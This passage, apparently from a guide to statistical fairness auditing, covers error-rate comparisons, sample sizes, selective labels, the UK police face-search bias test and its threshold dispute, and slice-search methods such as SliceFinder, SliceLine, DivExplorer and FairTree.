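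To compare two groups, the auditor should calculate an interval for the difference between their error rates. Checking whether the groups' separate intervals overlap can mislead. Suppose a system wrongly flags 60 of 600 people in group A and 90 of 600 in group B. The separate intervals are 7.8% to 12.7% and 12.4% to 18.1%, which overlap slightly. But the difference is 5 percentage points, with an interval from 1.3 to 8.7, so there is good evidence of a gap.

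The auditor can also work out in advance how many people a test needs. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap that exists, at 80%. Detecting a gap between error rates of 10% and 15% takes about 680 people per group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed, to about 2,500 for 10% and 12.5%. With only 60 people per group, a test would detect the gap between 10% and 15% about one time in eight. A finding of "no significant difference" from an audit of that size is therefore very little evidence that no gap exists, and the audit should publish the confidence interval so that readers can see this.

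The sample sizes needed to compare error rates include only people who could suffer the error. For false negatives in a disease test, those are the patients who have the disease. If 10% of patients in each group have it and an auditor needs 680 ill patients per group, the auditor must test about 6,800 patients per group.

### Borrowing strength for small intersections

Few test sets have 680 people in an intersection such as women over 60 at rural clinics. Partial pooling combines data from a small group with data from the other groups. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 10%, and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The auditor can estimate that variation by checking how much more the measured rates differ than they would by chance alone.

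In the simplest version, the overall rate then carries as much weight as m extra people, where m is the sampling variance for one person divided by the variance between groups. Here that is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² = 36. If a system wrongly flags 6 of 20 people in an intersection, the raw rate is 30% and the pooled rate is

(6 + 36 × 10%) / (20 + 36) = 17%

A group with 600 errors among 2,000 people also has a raw rate of 30%, but its pooled rate is 29.6% because its 2,000 people far outnumber the 36 that pooling adds. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average and stops tiny groups from filling the top and bottom of a ranking by chance.

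Pooling can hide high error rates in small groups that really are unusual. If the true rate for those 20 people is 30%, the pooled figure of 17% understates it by almost half. More elaborate models pull each intersection towards what its separate attributes predict, for instance by adding the effect of being a woman to the effect of being over 60. That is usually a better guess than the overall average, but it still understates a problem that occurs only when the two attributes combine, and finding such problems is the main reason to look at intersections. Publishing the raw counts next to the pooled rates helps, and a high raw rate in a small group is a good reason to collect more data.

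### When the test data has the wrong answers

Adding more people to the test data will not fix recorded outcomes that are wrong. Selective labels are a common cause of this problem. For example, fraud investigators learn the truth only about the claims they investigate, so the test data contains only those claims.

This can make two groups' false positive rates look different when they are the same. Suppose each group has 1,000 honest claimants and the system flags 100 of them, a false positive rate of 10%. In group A, investigators checked claims that looked odd, including those of 50 flagged honest claimants and 50 of the 900 unflagged ones. The measured rate for A is 50%. In group B, they checked a random half of everyone, including 50 flagged honest claimants and 450 unflagged ones, so the measured rate is still 10%.

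Selective labels can also hide a gap. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 ill patients, and a diagnostic system misses 20 in A and 40 in B. Every patient in A gets a confirmatory test. In B, doctors test all 60 ill patients the system catches but only 15 of the 40 it misses, and the hospital records the other 25 as healthy. The measured false negative rate in B is then 15 out of 75, or 20%, the same as in A. Differences in testing rates like those Chang and colleagues found in emergency departments could have this effect, though the differences they found were much smaller than in this example.

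Even if everyone has a label, the labels may be less reliable for one group. Suppose a clinic has 100 ill and 900 healthy patients, and the system flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy. If the records wrongly list a random half of the ill patients as healthy, 40 correct flags count as false positives. The measured false positive rate rises from 10% to 130 out of 950, or 13.7%, while the false negative rate stays at 20%. The same system would appear to perform better at a second clinic with accurate records.

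The best remedy for selective labels is to find out the true outcomes for a random sample of each group, including unflagged people. If people's chances of being checked varied but are known, the auditor can weight each checked person by one divided by their chance, as long as everyone had some chance of being checked. Otherwise, the auditor can report a range. Suppose 300 patients in group B were neither flagged nor tested. The false negative rate is 20% if none of them is ill and 43% if 10% are. For unreliable labels, independent experts can relabel a sample from each group without seeing the system's output.

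### The test of the UK police face search

Testers can avoid both problems by recruiting people whose true outcomes are already known. The UK's National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, did this when it tested the Police National Database's face search for the Home Office, the interior ministry. Police use the tool to compare an image of an unknown person, such as a CCTV still, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the results. Each search can return a list of candidates, which a trained operator and then an investigating officer are supposed to review.

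The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) reports a test with 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The laboratory searched for their faces in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. The database had equal numbers of men and women from each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, it contained another photograph of the volunteer. With no minimum match score, the program ranked the right person first in all but three of these searches.

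In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any candidate was a false match. With no threshold, every such search returns innocent people. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold, and it varied greatly by group.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives: Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
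| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Right person found, all subjects | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the error rates were 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

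The error rate is 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a difference of about 25 times that is hidden in the combined figure for Black subjects. If the effects of race and sex simply added up, the overall rates would predict 6.6% for Black women and 4.3% for Black men. A pooled model built on that assumption would have pulled the estimate for Black women down and the estimate for Black men up, making both less accurate.

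The choice between ratios and differences also affects which threshold looks fairer. When the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio between the error rates for Black and white women drops from about 99 to 5, but the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57.

The ratio of 99 is also uncertain. The standard error for white subjects, a measure of the uncertainty in their rate, is as large as the rate itself, as you would expect if all their false matches came from a single volunteer. One more such person could have halved the ratio. The gap is not in doubt, though. For Black women the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, which gives a rough interval of 5% to 15%. If their nearly 600 searches were independent, the standard error would be only about 1.2 points. But the searches came from just 60 women, and someone who resembles a stranger in one photograph will often do so in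 the next. An auditor should therefore judge sample size by the number of people rather than the number of images.

At a threshold of 0.90, the search produces no false matches but misses more of the people it should find. It found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it found 90.1% of women and 83.0% of men. That seven-point gap has a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. One of the laboratory's criteria treats a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, so this gap would pass even though its confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 14 points. Under that criterion, testing fewer people can make a system look fairer, because a gap of the same size is less likely to be statistically significant in a smaller test.

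The laboratory also examined whose photographs come up as false matches, since those people might become suspects. It took the top candidates at a threshold of 0.70 and calculated each group's share of them under different mixes of searches. If police searched equally for all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of these candidates and white men 4%. If searches followed arrest figures, in which about 1% are Black women and 69% are white men, Black women would make up 9% of the candidates and white men 29%. The laboratory concludes that the people police search for can affect the candidate lists more than bias in the algorithm does. This is true of the shares, but when the person is not in the database, a search for a Black woman is still more than eight times as likely to produce a false match as a search for a white man. The shares would also be different in the real database, which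 does not hold equal numbers of each group.

The test did not establish what caused the gap in error rates. The laboratory did not examine the training data or retrain the program, so a shortage of Black women among the training images is only one possible explanation, and some of the gap might remain even with ideal data. The rates also cannot be applied directly to police work. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many CCTV stills, and the real database is about a hundred times as large, which creates many more chances for a false match.

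### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem from an earlier review by the laboratory in September 2024, more than a year before the results came out. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

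That drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the lost candidates were the right person. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed most false matches and reduced correct ones by less than two percentage points. Correct matches probably score lower on blurred CCTV stills, so police may have lost far more of them. Checking a random sample of the lost candidates could have shown roughly what share were the right person.

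The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. According to the Home Office's summary, the program finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the table, only settings of 0.80 and below reach 99%, and those are the ones with large gaps between groups. The data regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before it responded in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), where it expressed disappointment at not being told sooner.

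The program, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, dates from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the company has since reached version 5.9. The Home Office bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, instead of updating Cognitec's program. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers, the new program made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale.

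This result is much better, but it comes from the same good photographs and small groups. Although none of the 60 Black women had a false match, the share of Black women whose photographs would trigger a false match could still be as high as 6%. Gaps also reappeared outside that range. At a strict threshold of 7727, the program found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women, whereas the old program at its strictest setting found a larger share of Black women than Black men.

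The Home Office planned to test the replacement in operation in early 2026. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Human review was weaker than the Home Office had described. Some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence, and some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several faces. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. If the inspectorate and the police chiefs counted matches in the same way, the 74% rate suggests that forces were still using a low threshold.

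The government now intends to legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police who use face recognition, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body would need to monitor the threshold as well as the software, because the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test leaves the police to decide on any later changes to the settings.

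## Searching tabular data for harmed groups nobody named

An audit of named groups finds failures only in the groups someone chose to check. When the test data is a table, with one row per person and one column per attribute, an auditor can also run a program that searches combinations of attributes for groups on which the system does unusually badly. Researchers call such a group a slice. The program can use only the attributes in the table, so auditors need other methods, such as clustering similar people, when the data has no demographic columns.

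The main difficulty is the number of possible groups. Suppose a table has five attributes with four values each. A group can fix each attribute at one of its values or leave it open, which gives 5⁵ − 1 = 3,124 groups besides the whole population. If the system is equally accurate for everyone and the auditor tests every group at the 5% level, about 156 groups will seem to do significantly worse purely by chance. Most of the groups are also small. This is how they would look in a table of 10,000 people spread evenly over the values:

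| Attributes fixed | Number of groups | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 160 | 625 |
| 3 | 640 | 156 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 39 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10 |

### One search by hand

Suppose the system errs on 10% of people overall, and a search finds one slice of 200 people with 50 errors and another of 8 people with 4 errors. Sorting the slices by error rate would put the smaller one first, because its rate is 50% and the larger one's is 25%.

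For each slice, the auditor can calculate the chance of at least that many errors if the true error rate were 10%. For n people and k errors, this is

p = Σ C(n, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. For the slice of 8, p is about 0.005. For the slice of 200, it is about one in a billion.

A p-value of 0.005 would be good evidence if the auditor had picked the group beforehand. But the search tried 3,124 groups, and if all of them had eight people, about 16 would have four or more errors by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.000016 here and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The slice of 200 passes easily, but the slice of 8 would have needed seven errors to pass.

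The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. That p-value and all the smaller ones count as findings, and on average at most about 5% of them should be false. The slice of 8 would pass only if at least 314 of the 3,124 groups had p-values as small as its own.

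Failing the test does not clear the slice of 8, which is too small to settle the question either way.

### Lattice search

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present SliceFinder, which starts with the most general groups and adds one condition at a time. It first cuts numerical attributes such as age into ranges. For each group with a single condition, it then compares the model's average loss inside the group with the average for everyone else:

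φ = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(σ²inside + σ²outside)

The σ² terms are the variances of individual losses, so the effect size φ measures the gap relative to how much losses vary between people. SliceFinder runs a significance test on each group whose effect size reaches a chosen threshold, starting with the largest group. It lists the groups that pass without dividing them further, then adds another condition to each remaining group and repeats the process until it has listed as many groups as the user asked for.

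If the two slices in the worked example come from a table of 10,000 people, the effect size is 0.41 for the slice of 200 and 0.97 for the slice of 8. Effect size ranks the tiny slice higher, as the raw error rate does, so SliceFinder also needs the significance test.

Bonferroni correction is hard to use in SliceFinder because the number of groups to be tested isn't known in advance. SliceFinder instead uses α-investing, which starts with a budget of false-alarm risk. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery adds to it. Chung and colleagues stake the whole budget on every test because they assume that most real problems turn up early, among the large groups. A small harmed group is tested late, when earlier tests that found nothing may have used up the budget.

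The search divides only groups it has not listed, so it can also miss a badly harmed group inside a mildly harmed one. If it lists women at an error rate of 20%, it never checks women over 60, whose rate might be 45%. It does find women over 60 when they stand out but women as a whole and people over 60 as a whole do not.

A model can have a higher loss on one group without treating that group unfairly. Chung and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earns over $50,000. Its loss was 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, which they consider a possible violation of equalised odds. However, far fewer women than men in this data earn that much, so a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income. Suppose a model misses 40% of high earners and wrongly flags 5% of low earners in each of two groups. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second are high earners,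 the model satisfies equalised odds but errs on 15.5% of the first group and 8.5% of the second. To look for gaps in false positive rates, the auditor should run the search only on people whose true outcome is negative.

*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) finds the highest-scoring slices exactly, even in large tables. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove people and errors from it. If a slice has 60 people and 6 errors, none of its subdivisions can have more of either, which puts an upper limit on their scores. When that limit is lower than the scores already on the list, SliceLine skips all the subdivisions at once. The Apache Software Foundation distributes a free version.

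The score is

α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (people in table / people in slice − 1)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the error counts relative to the size. SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores, so α largely decides which groups an auditor can find. With α at 0.6, the slice of 200 in a table of 10,000 gets 0.9 for its errors and loses 19.6 for its size. Even if the system had erred on all 200 people, the slice would have earned only 5.4. An auditor would need to raise α above 0.97 to find it.

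This preference for large slices makes sense for developers who want to raise a model's overall accuracy. It suits a fairness audit less well, because belonging to a small group does not make an error less harmful to the person it affects.

### Frequent-pattern search

*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) introduces DivExplorer, a tool that finds every combination of attribute values covering at least a minimum share of the table. It relies on frequent-pattern algorithms, which retailers use to find products that customers often buy together. For each combination, it calculates the divergence, the difference between the group's error rate and the overall one. If a combination is too rare, the tool can skip every more specific version of it, as in a coverage search. In a table of 10,000 people, with a minimum of 1%, it reports on every group of 100 or more, including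 high-error groups inside other high-error groups, which SliceFinder would miss.

DivExplorer also uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide a group's divergence among its attribute values. Suppose the error rate is 10% overall, 12% for women, 13% for people over 60 and 25% for women over 60, which gives women over 60 a divergence of 15 points. Adding "woman" to the description raises the divergence by 2 points if it comes first and by 12 if it comes after "over 60", so it contributes the average, 7 points. "Over 60" contributes the other 8. These contributions are much larger than the divergences of 2 points for all women and 3 points for everyone over 60, which shows that most of the problem comes from the combination.

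A complete list is long and repetitive. If women over 60 have an error rate of 25%, women over 60 at rural clinics may well have one of 25.4%. DivExplorer's documentation describes an option that removes a group when a simpler description has nearly the same divergence.

Like SliceFinder and SliceLine, the original DivExplorer needs someone to divide age or income into ranges first. Narrow ranges may contain too few people, while wide ones may mix harmed people with others. The project's hierarchical version, published in 2023, keeps ranges of several widths and can use different widths in different groups, so someone aged 63 might count as over 60 in one group and as 60 to 65 in another. It still excludes groups that fall below a minimum share of the data, however harmed they are.

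### Scanning for biased predictions

A moderate bias can be spread over several related groups, none of which is large enough to stand out. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, search for such cases with a method from disease surveillance called a scan statistic. Their bias scan looks for the group whose outcomes differ most from the model's predicted risks. A group S gets the score

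score(S) = max over q of [ln(q) × Σ yᵢ − Σ ln(1 − pᵢ + q × pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is a person's predicted risk, yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and both sums cover everyone in S. The number q multiplies the predicted odds, so q = 3 means that the true odds are three times what the model predicted. Suppose the model gives 200 people a risk of 10% each and 50 of them have the outcome. The best fit is q = 3 and the score is 18.5. If 4 of 8 such people have the outcome, q is 9 but the score is only 4.1, because the score counts how much evidence there is as well as how large the bias is.

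A group in this search can include several values of the same attribute, such as people who are either under 25 or over 60. Five attributes with four values each then give 15⁵ = 759,375 groups, far more than the 3,124 possible when each attribute is either fixed at one value or ignored. The scan avoids testing them all by improving one attribute at a time. For any fixed q, each value of the attribute either raises or lowers the score, so the best set contains exactly the values that raise it. For an attribute with four values, the scan needs to try at most 7 of the 15 possible sets. It then moves to another attribute and continues until the score stops rising.

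To test the highest-scoring group, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes as if every predicted risk were correct, repeat the whole search on the simulated data, and check how often it produces a score at least as high. This corrects for the many groups the search could have picked.

Zhang and Neill applied the scan to the records of 6,172 people whom COMPAS had scored. The scores implied that 60% of people with more than five earlier offences would reoffend, but 72% did. For people with no earlier offences, the scores implied 38%, but 29% reoffended. After adjusting the predictions for earlier offences, they found two further groups. Men under 25 reoffended more often than predicted (60% against 50%), while 202 women arrested for minor offences reoffended less often (21% against 38%). The second group includes only women with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason why scores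 of 4 or 7 should be different, so the search has probably fitted some noise along with any real bias.

The scan compares a group's predictions with its own outcomes, so it cannot show whether the system treats the group worse than similar people outside it. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, extend it to make that comparison. The auditor chooses a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a fairness measure, such as the false positive rate. The program then takes the following steps:

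1. It keeps only the people who could suffer the error, here those who did not reoffend.
2. It gives more weight to people outside the class who resemble its members in their other attributes, and uses them to estimate how often the system would flag each member if class made no difference.
3. It searches for the subgroup of the class whose actual flags exceed that estimate most clearly.
4. It shuffles who belongs to the class many times and repeats the search each time, to see how often chance alone gives as high a score.

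The last step is slow. One search of the COMPAS data took about 90 seconds, so a thousand shuffles would take about a day on one machine. The estimates in the second step can also be misleading if the statistical model behind them fits the data poorly.

On COMPAS, the scan for false positives picked out Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44% of Black men and 19% of others as high risk. The gap for Black defendants of both sexes was nearly as wide, at 42% against 20%. Combining race and sex therefore revealed only a little more here than an audit by race alone would.

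The results for age depended on the fairness measure. Among people arrested for serious offences who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 55% of those under 25 as high risk, compared with 29% of older people, which seems to harm the young. But when Boxer and colleagues scanned for groups with a low positive predictive value (the share of people rated high risk who reoffend), they found men aged 25 and over with at most five earlier offences. Of the men in this group rated high risk, 52% reoffended, compared with 67% for younger men with similar records. This suggests that COMPAS overstates the older men's risk.

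Part of the false positive gap probably comes from base rates, since 56% of the younger defendants reoffended, compared with 46% of the older ones. When Boxer and colleagues simulated well-calibrated predictions, raising a group's base rate was enough to make the false positive scans flag it. The data also counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so the records may be less accurate for people whom the police watch more closely.

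### Tree methods

A decision tree splits the table at the attribute and cut-off that best separate high errors from low ones, then splits each resulting group the same way. Cut-offs for attributes such as age can be found from the data, and the final groups are easy to describe. But the groups never overlap, so if women and rural patients are both harmed, a tree that splits by sex first will divide rural patients among separate groups.

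Trees can also miss a harmed intersection completely. Consider a system with these error rates, where all four groups are the same size:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Urban clinics | 5% | 15% |
| Rural clinics | 15% | 5% |

The error rate is 10% for women, men, urban clinics and rural clinics. Neither sex nor clinic location alone separates high error rates from low ones, so an ordinary decision tree stops splitting before it reaches combinations of the two, such as women at rural clinics.

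von Zahn, Hinz and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Locating disparities in machine learning*, grow 25 trees instead of one. Each uses a random part of the data and can choose from only a few random attributes at each division, so some trees are forced to divide by sex or clinic even when neither looks promising. On simulated data with this kind of hidden pattern, their method found the responsible attributes more often than either a single tree or an adapted version of Zhang and Neill's scan. Boxer and colleagues restart their scan from random groups, which should make it less likely to miss such patterns.

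FairTree, which Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapted from methods for finding unfair exam questions, tests for a change in errors along a continuous attribute before choosing a cut-off. It sorts people by age, for example, and adds up their residuals, the differences between predicted and true values, after subtracting the average residual. If the errors have nothing to do with age, the running total stays fairly close to zero. The test statistic is

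S = max over k of |Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)| / (σ√n), summed over the first k people

where Rᵢ is a person's residual, R̄ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. A value above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose 400 people have residuals with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the youngest 100 average 0.3. The running total reaches 30 after those 100 people, so S is at least 30 / (0.5 × 20) = 3, and FairTree divides the data there. Because this is one test of the whole age range, the auditor doesn't have to correct for every possible cut-off. FairTree does apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes.

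A second test uses squared residuals to detect a change in the residuals' spread. FairTree can therefore distinguish bias, where predictions for a group are too high or too low on average, from variance, where they are less consistent. An essay grader would show bias if it took half a point off every non-native speaker's essay, and variance if it graded some of those essays accurately and others almost at random. In simulations with 500 people, FairTree correctly identified 89% of cases with only bias and 83% of those with only variance.

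Debelak suggests that high variance often indicates too little good data on a group, while bias may require a change to the model. This pattern can help suggest a cause, but it can't confirm one. For a yes-or-no outcome, even perfect risk estimates leave residuals with a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the risk. That variance is 0.09 at a risk of 10% and 0.24 at 40%, so a group with a higher base rate can show more variance even when nothing is wrong with its data.

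Debelak also compared FairTree with SliceLine on simulated data in which half of the people had a shifted average error. With 500 people and a shift of 0.2, FairTree detected a problem in 94% of datasets, and it raised a false alarm in 3% of those without a shift. With α at 0.6, SliceLine found nothing, because half the population would need errors at least 67% above average to get a positive score. With α at 0.9, it flagged 34% of the datasets with the shift and 26% of those without. The comparison favours FairTree because SliceLine received only squared errors, which a small shift barely changes. FairTree also had trouble with small groups. When a shift of 0.25 affected only 50 of the 500 people, it detected the problem in 32% of datasets.

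Grouping ages into ranges can change which group a search finds. In a test on census data, Debelak added a constant error to a model's predictions for everyone under 25, and FairTree detected that the error varied with age. When Debelak grouped ages by decade, FairTree placed the cut-off at 35, because one range included both affected and unaffected people. SliceLine missed the added error in the grouped data and reported men instead.

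### Confirming what a search finds

Even a real problem usually looks worse in the data used to find it, because a search favours groups in which chance has added to the errors. Zhang and Neill split several datasets in half, searched one half of each, and checked their findings on the other. The biases in the second half went in the same direction but were smaller.

For this reason, von Zahn and colleagues find groups in one random half of the table and test them on the other, so they need to correct only for the groups that reach the second half. Suppose the auditor takes ten groups forward, including the two slices from the worked example. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 instead of 0.000016. The slice of 200 has about 100 people in the second half, and 25 errors among them would give a p-value of about 0.00001. The slice of 8 has about four people there, and would need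 at least three errors among them to meet the threshold. Even if their true error rate is 50%, that happens only 31% of the time.

The error rates in the audit's report should also come from the second half. If a person appears in several rows, all of those rows should go in the same half. Otherwise, the auditor will partly be confirming a finding on the same people it came from. Splitting the data doesn't protect against faults that both halves share. For example, if a hospital records untested patients as healthy, the same false pattern will appear in both halves.

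Splitting the data leaves fewer people for both the search and the test, so for small tables it may be better to repeat the whole search on shuffled data, as Boxer and colleagues do. That works only if a program makes every choice. With *Divisi* (2025), an interactive tool, analysts re-rank and refine groups as they explore. The tool helped 13 practitioners find surprising patterns in a study, but nobody can count all the comparisons a person makes while exploring, so the safest check is to test the groups on a half of the data that the analyst hasn't touched.

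Auditors can also reduce the number of tests before they start. *AutoSlicer* (2022) lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes. In the opening example, a maximum of two attributes leaves 180 groups and raises the Bonferroni threshold to 0.00028. That maximum also rules out every intersection of three attributes, so auditors should set the limits before looking at any errors and state them.

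Finally, it helps to repeat the search with different random starts or on random samples of the table. The exact descriptions of the groups will often change, so the auditor should check how much the groups overlap. Boxer and colleagues measure this by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. If one run finds 200 people and another finds 240, with 180 in common, the overlap is 180 / 260 = 69%. A group whose boundary moves from 60 to 57 is probably the same finding. If a group vanishes in most runs, the auditor should put little trust in it. Stability alone is weak evidence, though, because all the runs share the same data and can repeat the same chance pattern.

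Even with these safeguards, the search may miss a harmed group. Ruling that out requires methods that check a whole family of groups at once.

### A stress test of a clinical audit

Searching is one part of an audit, and the other parts can fail too. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built an audit pipeline for clinical risk models and tried to make each part fail. The pipeline tests attributes chosen in advance and does not search for new groups. They ran 48 simulations of 12,000 patients each, three for each of 16 diseases, using different random numbers each time. The simulated patients had 15 attributes, such as income, insurance, race and age, which the risk models did not receive directly. Because they had created the disparities, they knew which ones the audit should find.

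They measured each disparity as the gap between groups in false negative rates or false positive rates, whichever was larger. A gap's size was a poor guide to its statistical significance. The gap by race averaged 27 percentage points but was significant in only 11 of the 16 diseases, while the gap by food security averaged 19 points and was significant in all 16. The race comparison included a group with about nine ill patients, whereas the smaller food-security group had 123.

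Roy and colleagues therefore rearranged the sample-size formula for comparing two error rates to find the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect. They assumed an error rate of 30% and used the number of ill patients in the smallest group as the sample size. For age, that number was 30, so the smallest detectable gap was about 33 percentage points. The measured gap of 11 points was much smaller and was not significant for any disease. Dividing each gap by its detectable minimum better predicted which attributes would be significant, raising the rank correlation from 0.56 to 0.78.

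The minimum is only a rough guide. Twelve of the 15 attributes had gaps below it, but for seven of those the gaps were significant in every disease. This may be partly because the formula uses only the number of ill patients, while a gap in false positive rates depends on healthy patients, who are more numerous. The largest gap, 70 points for combinations of race and insurance, was not tested for significance, and its smallest group had about three ill patients.

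Another part of the pipeline tries to identify the cause of a disparity. It replaces the values of suspected proxies in the disadvantaged group with those of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. It also checks how much the recorded outcomes disagree with the predictions. When there was only one cause and the test was given the correct proxies, it was right in all 144 cases. When Roy and colleagues gave it unrelated columns instead, it was wrong in all 48 cases. Without any warning, it reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. When misleading proxies and faulty labels were both present, it named only one of them each time, because its rule allows only one answer. An audit that uses such a test should list the columns it checked and the reasons for choosing them.

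Roy and colleagues also tried two corrections. Setting a separate threshold for each insurance group reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. Recalibrating the scores within each group improved calibration in 33 runs, but reduced the error gap in only 19 and widened it in 28. Better calibration is therefore not evidence that error rates have become more equal.

The last part monitors the gap after release. It adds up how far the gap exceeds its usual level in successive batches of 1,200 patients and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. At the middle of three settings, it detected 40 of 48 deliberate changes, after about 3,000 patients on average. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in simulations that used one of the three sets of random numbers. Seven of the eight missed changes came from another set. Results differed little between diseases.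 A hospital that copies an alarm threshold from elsewhere could therefore get many false alarms or miss a real change, so it should set the threshold using data from its own patients.

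## Checking every group in a large family at once

To avoid missing a harmed group, an auditor can define a family of groups, such as every combination of sex, age range and ethnicity, and try to limit how unfairly the system treats any of them.

Checking each attribute separately is not enough. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population of men and women who are either blue or green, with equal numbers in all four combinations. A system flags every blue man and every green woman, and nobody else.

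| Share flagged | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both colours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then blue people with green people, finds a flag rate of 50% in all four groups. If half the people in each combination of gender and color truly have the outcome, the false positive rates follow the same pattern.

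Milder versions occur in real data. Kearns and colleagues trained models on four datasets, equalising false positive rates for each protected attribute separately. On three of the four, some groups defined by combinations of attributes still fared much worse than they did under models trained to account for combinations. On the fourth, which covers who passes the American bar exam, fairness on single attributes was nearly enough. That dataset has only four protected attributes, but one of the other three has even fewer, so having few attributes doesn't guarantee that checking each one separately is enough.

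### A measure for the whole family

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, define the unfairness of a system towards a group g as

unfairness(g) = share of people who are in g × |flag rate in g − overall flag rate|

A system satisfies subgroup fairness if this number is at most some limit γ for every group in the family. For blue men it is 0.25 × |1 − 0.5| = 0.125, and it is the same for the other three combinations. For men as a whole it is 0.5 × 0 = 0. To compare false positive rates, the auditor uses those rates in the formula and replaces the group's share with the fraction of all people who are in the group and have a negative true outcome. If half of each combination has a negative outcome, the number for blue men is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

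Multiplying by the group's size keeps tiny groups from dominating the result by chance. In a dataset of 10,000 people, chance could easily shift the flag rate of a group of ten by 30 percentage points, but that adds only 0.0003 to the group's measured unfairness. One dataset can therefore give good estimates for every group at once. As with the maximum subgroup discrepancy, the number of people needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

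### Auditing as a prediction problem

The auditor still has to find the worst group among possibly millions. Kearns and colleagues turn this search into an ordinary machine learning task, in which the auditor trains a second model to predict the system's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If some simple rule predicts the decisions better than a constant guess, the people it picks out, or everyone else, have an unusual flag rate.

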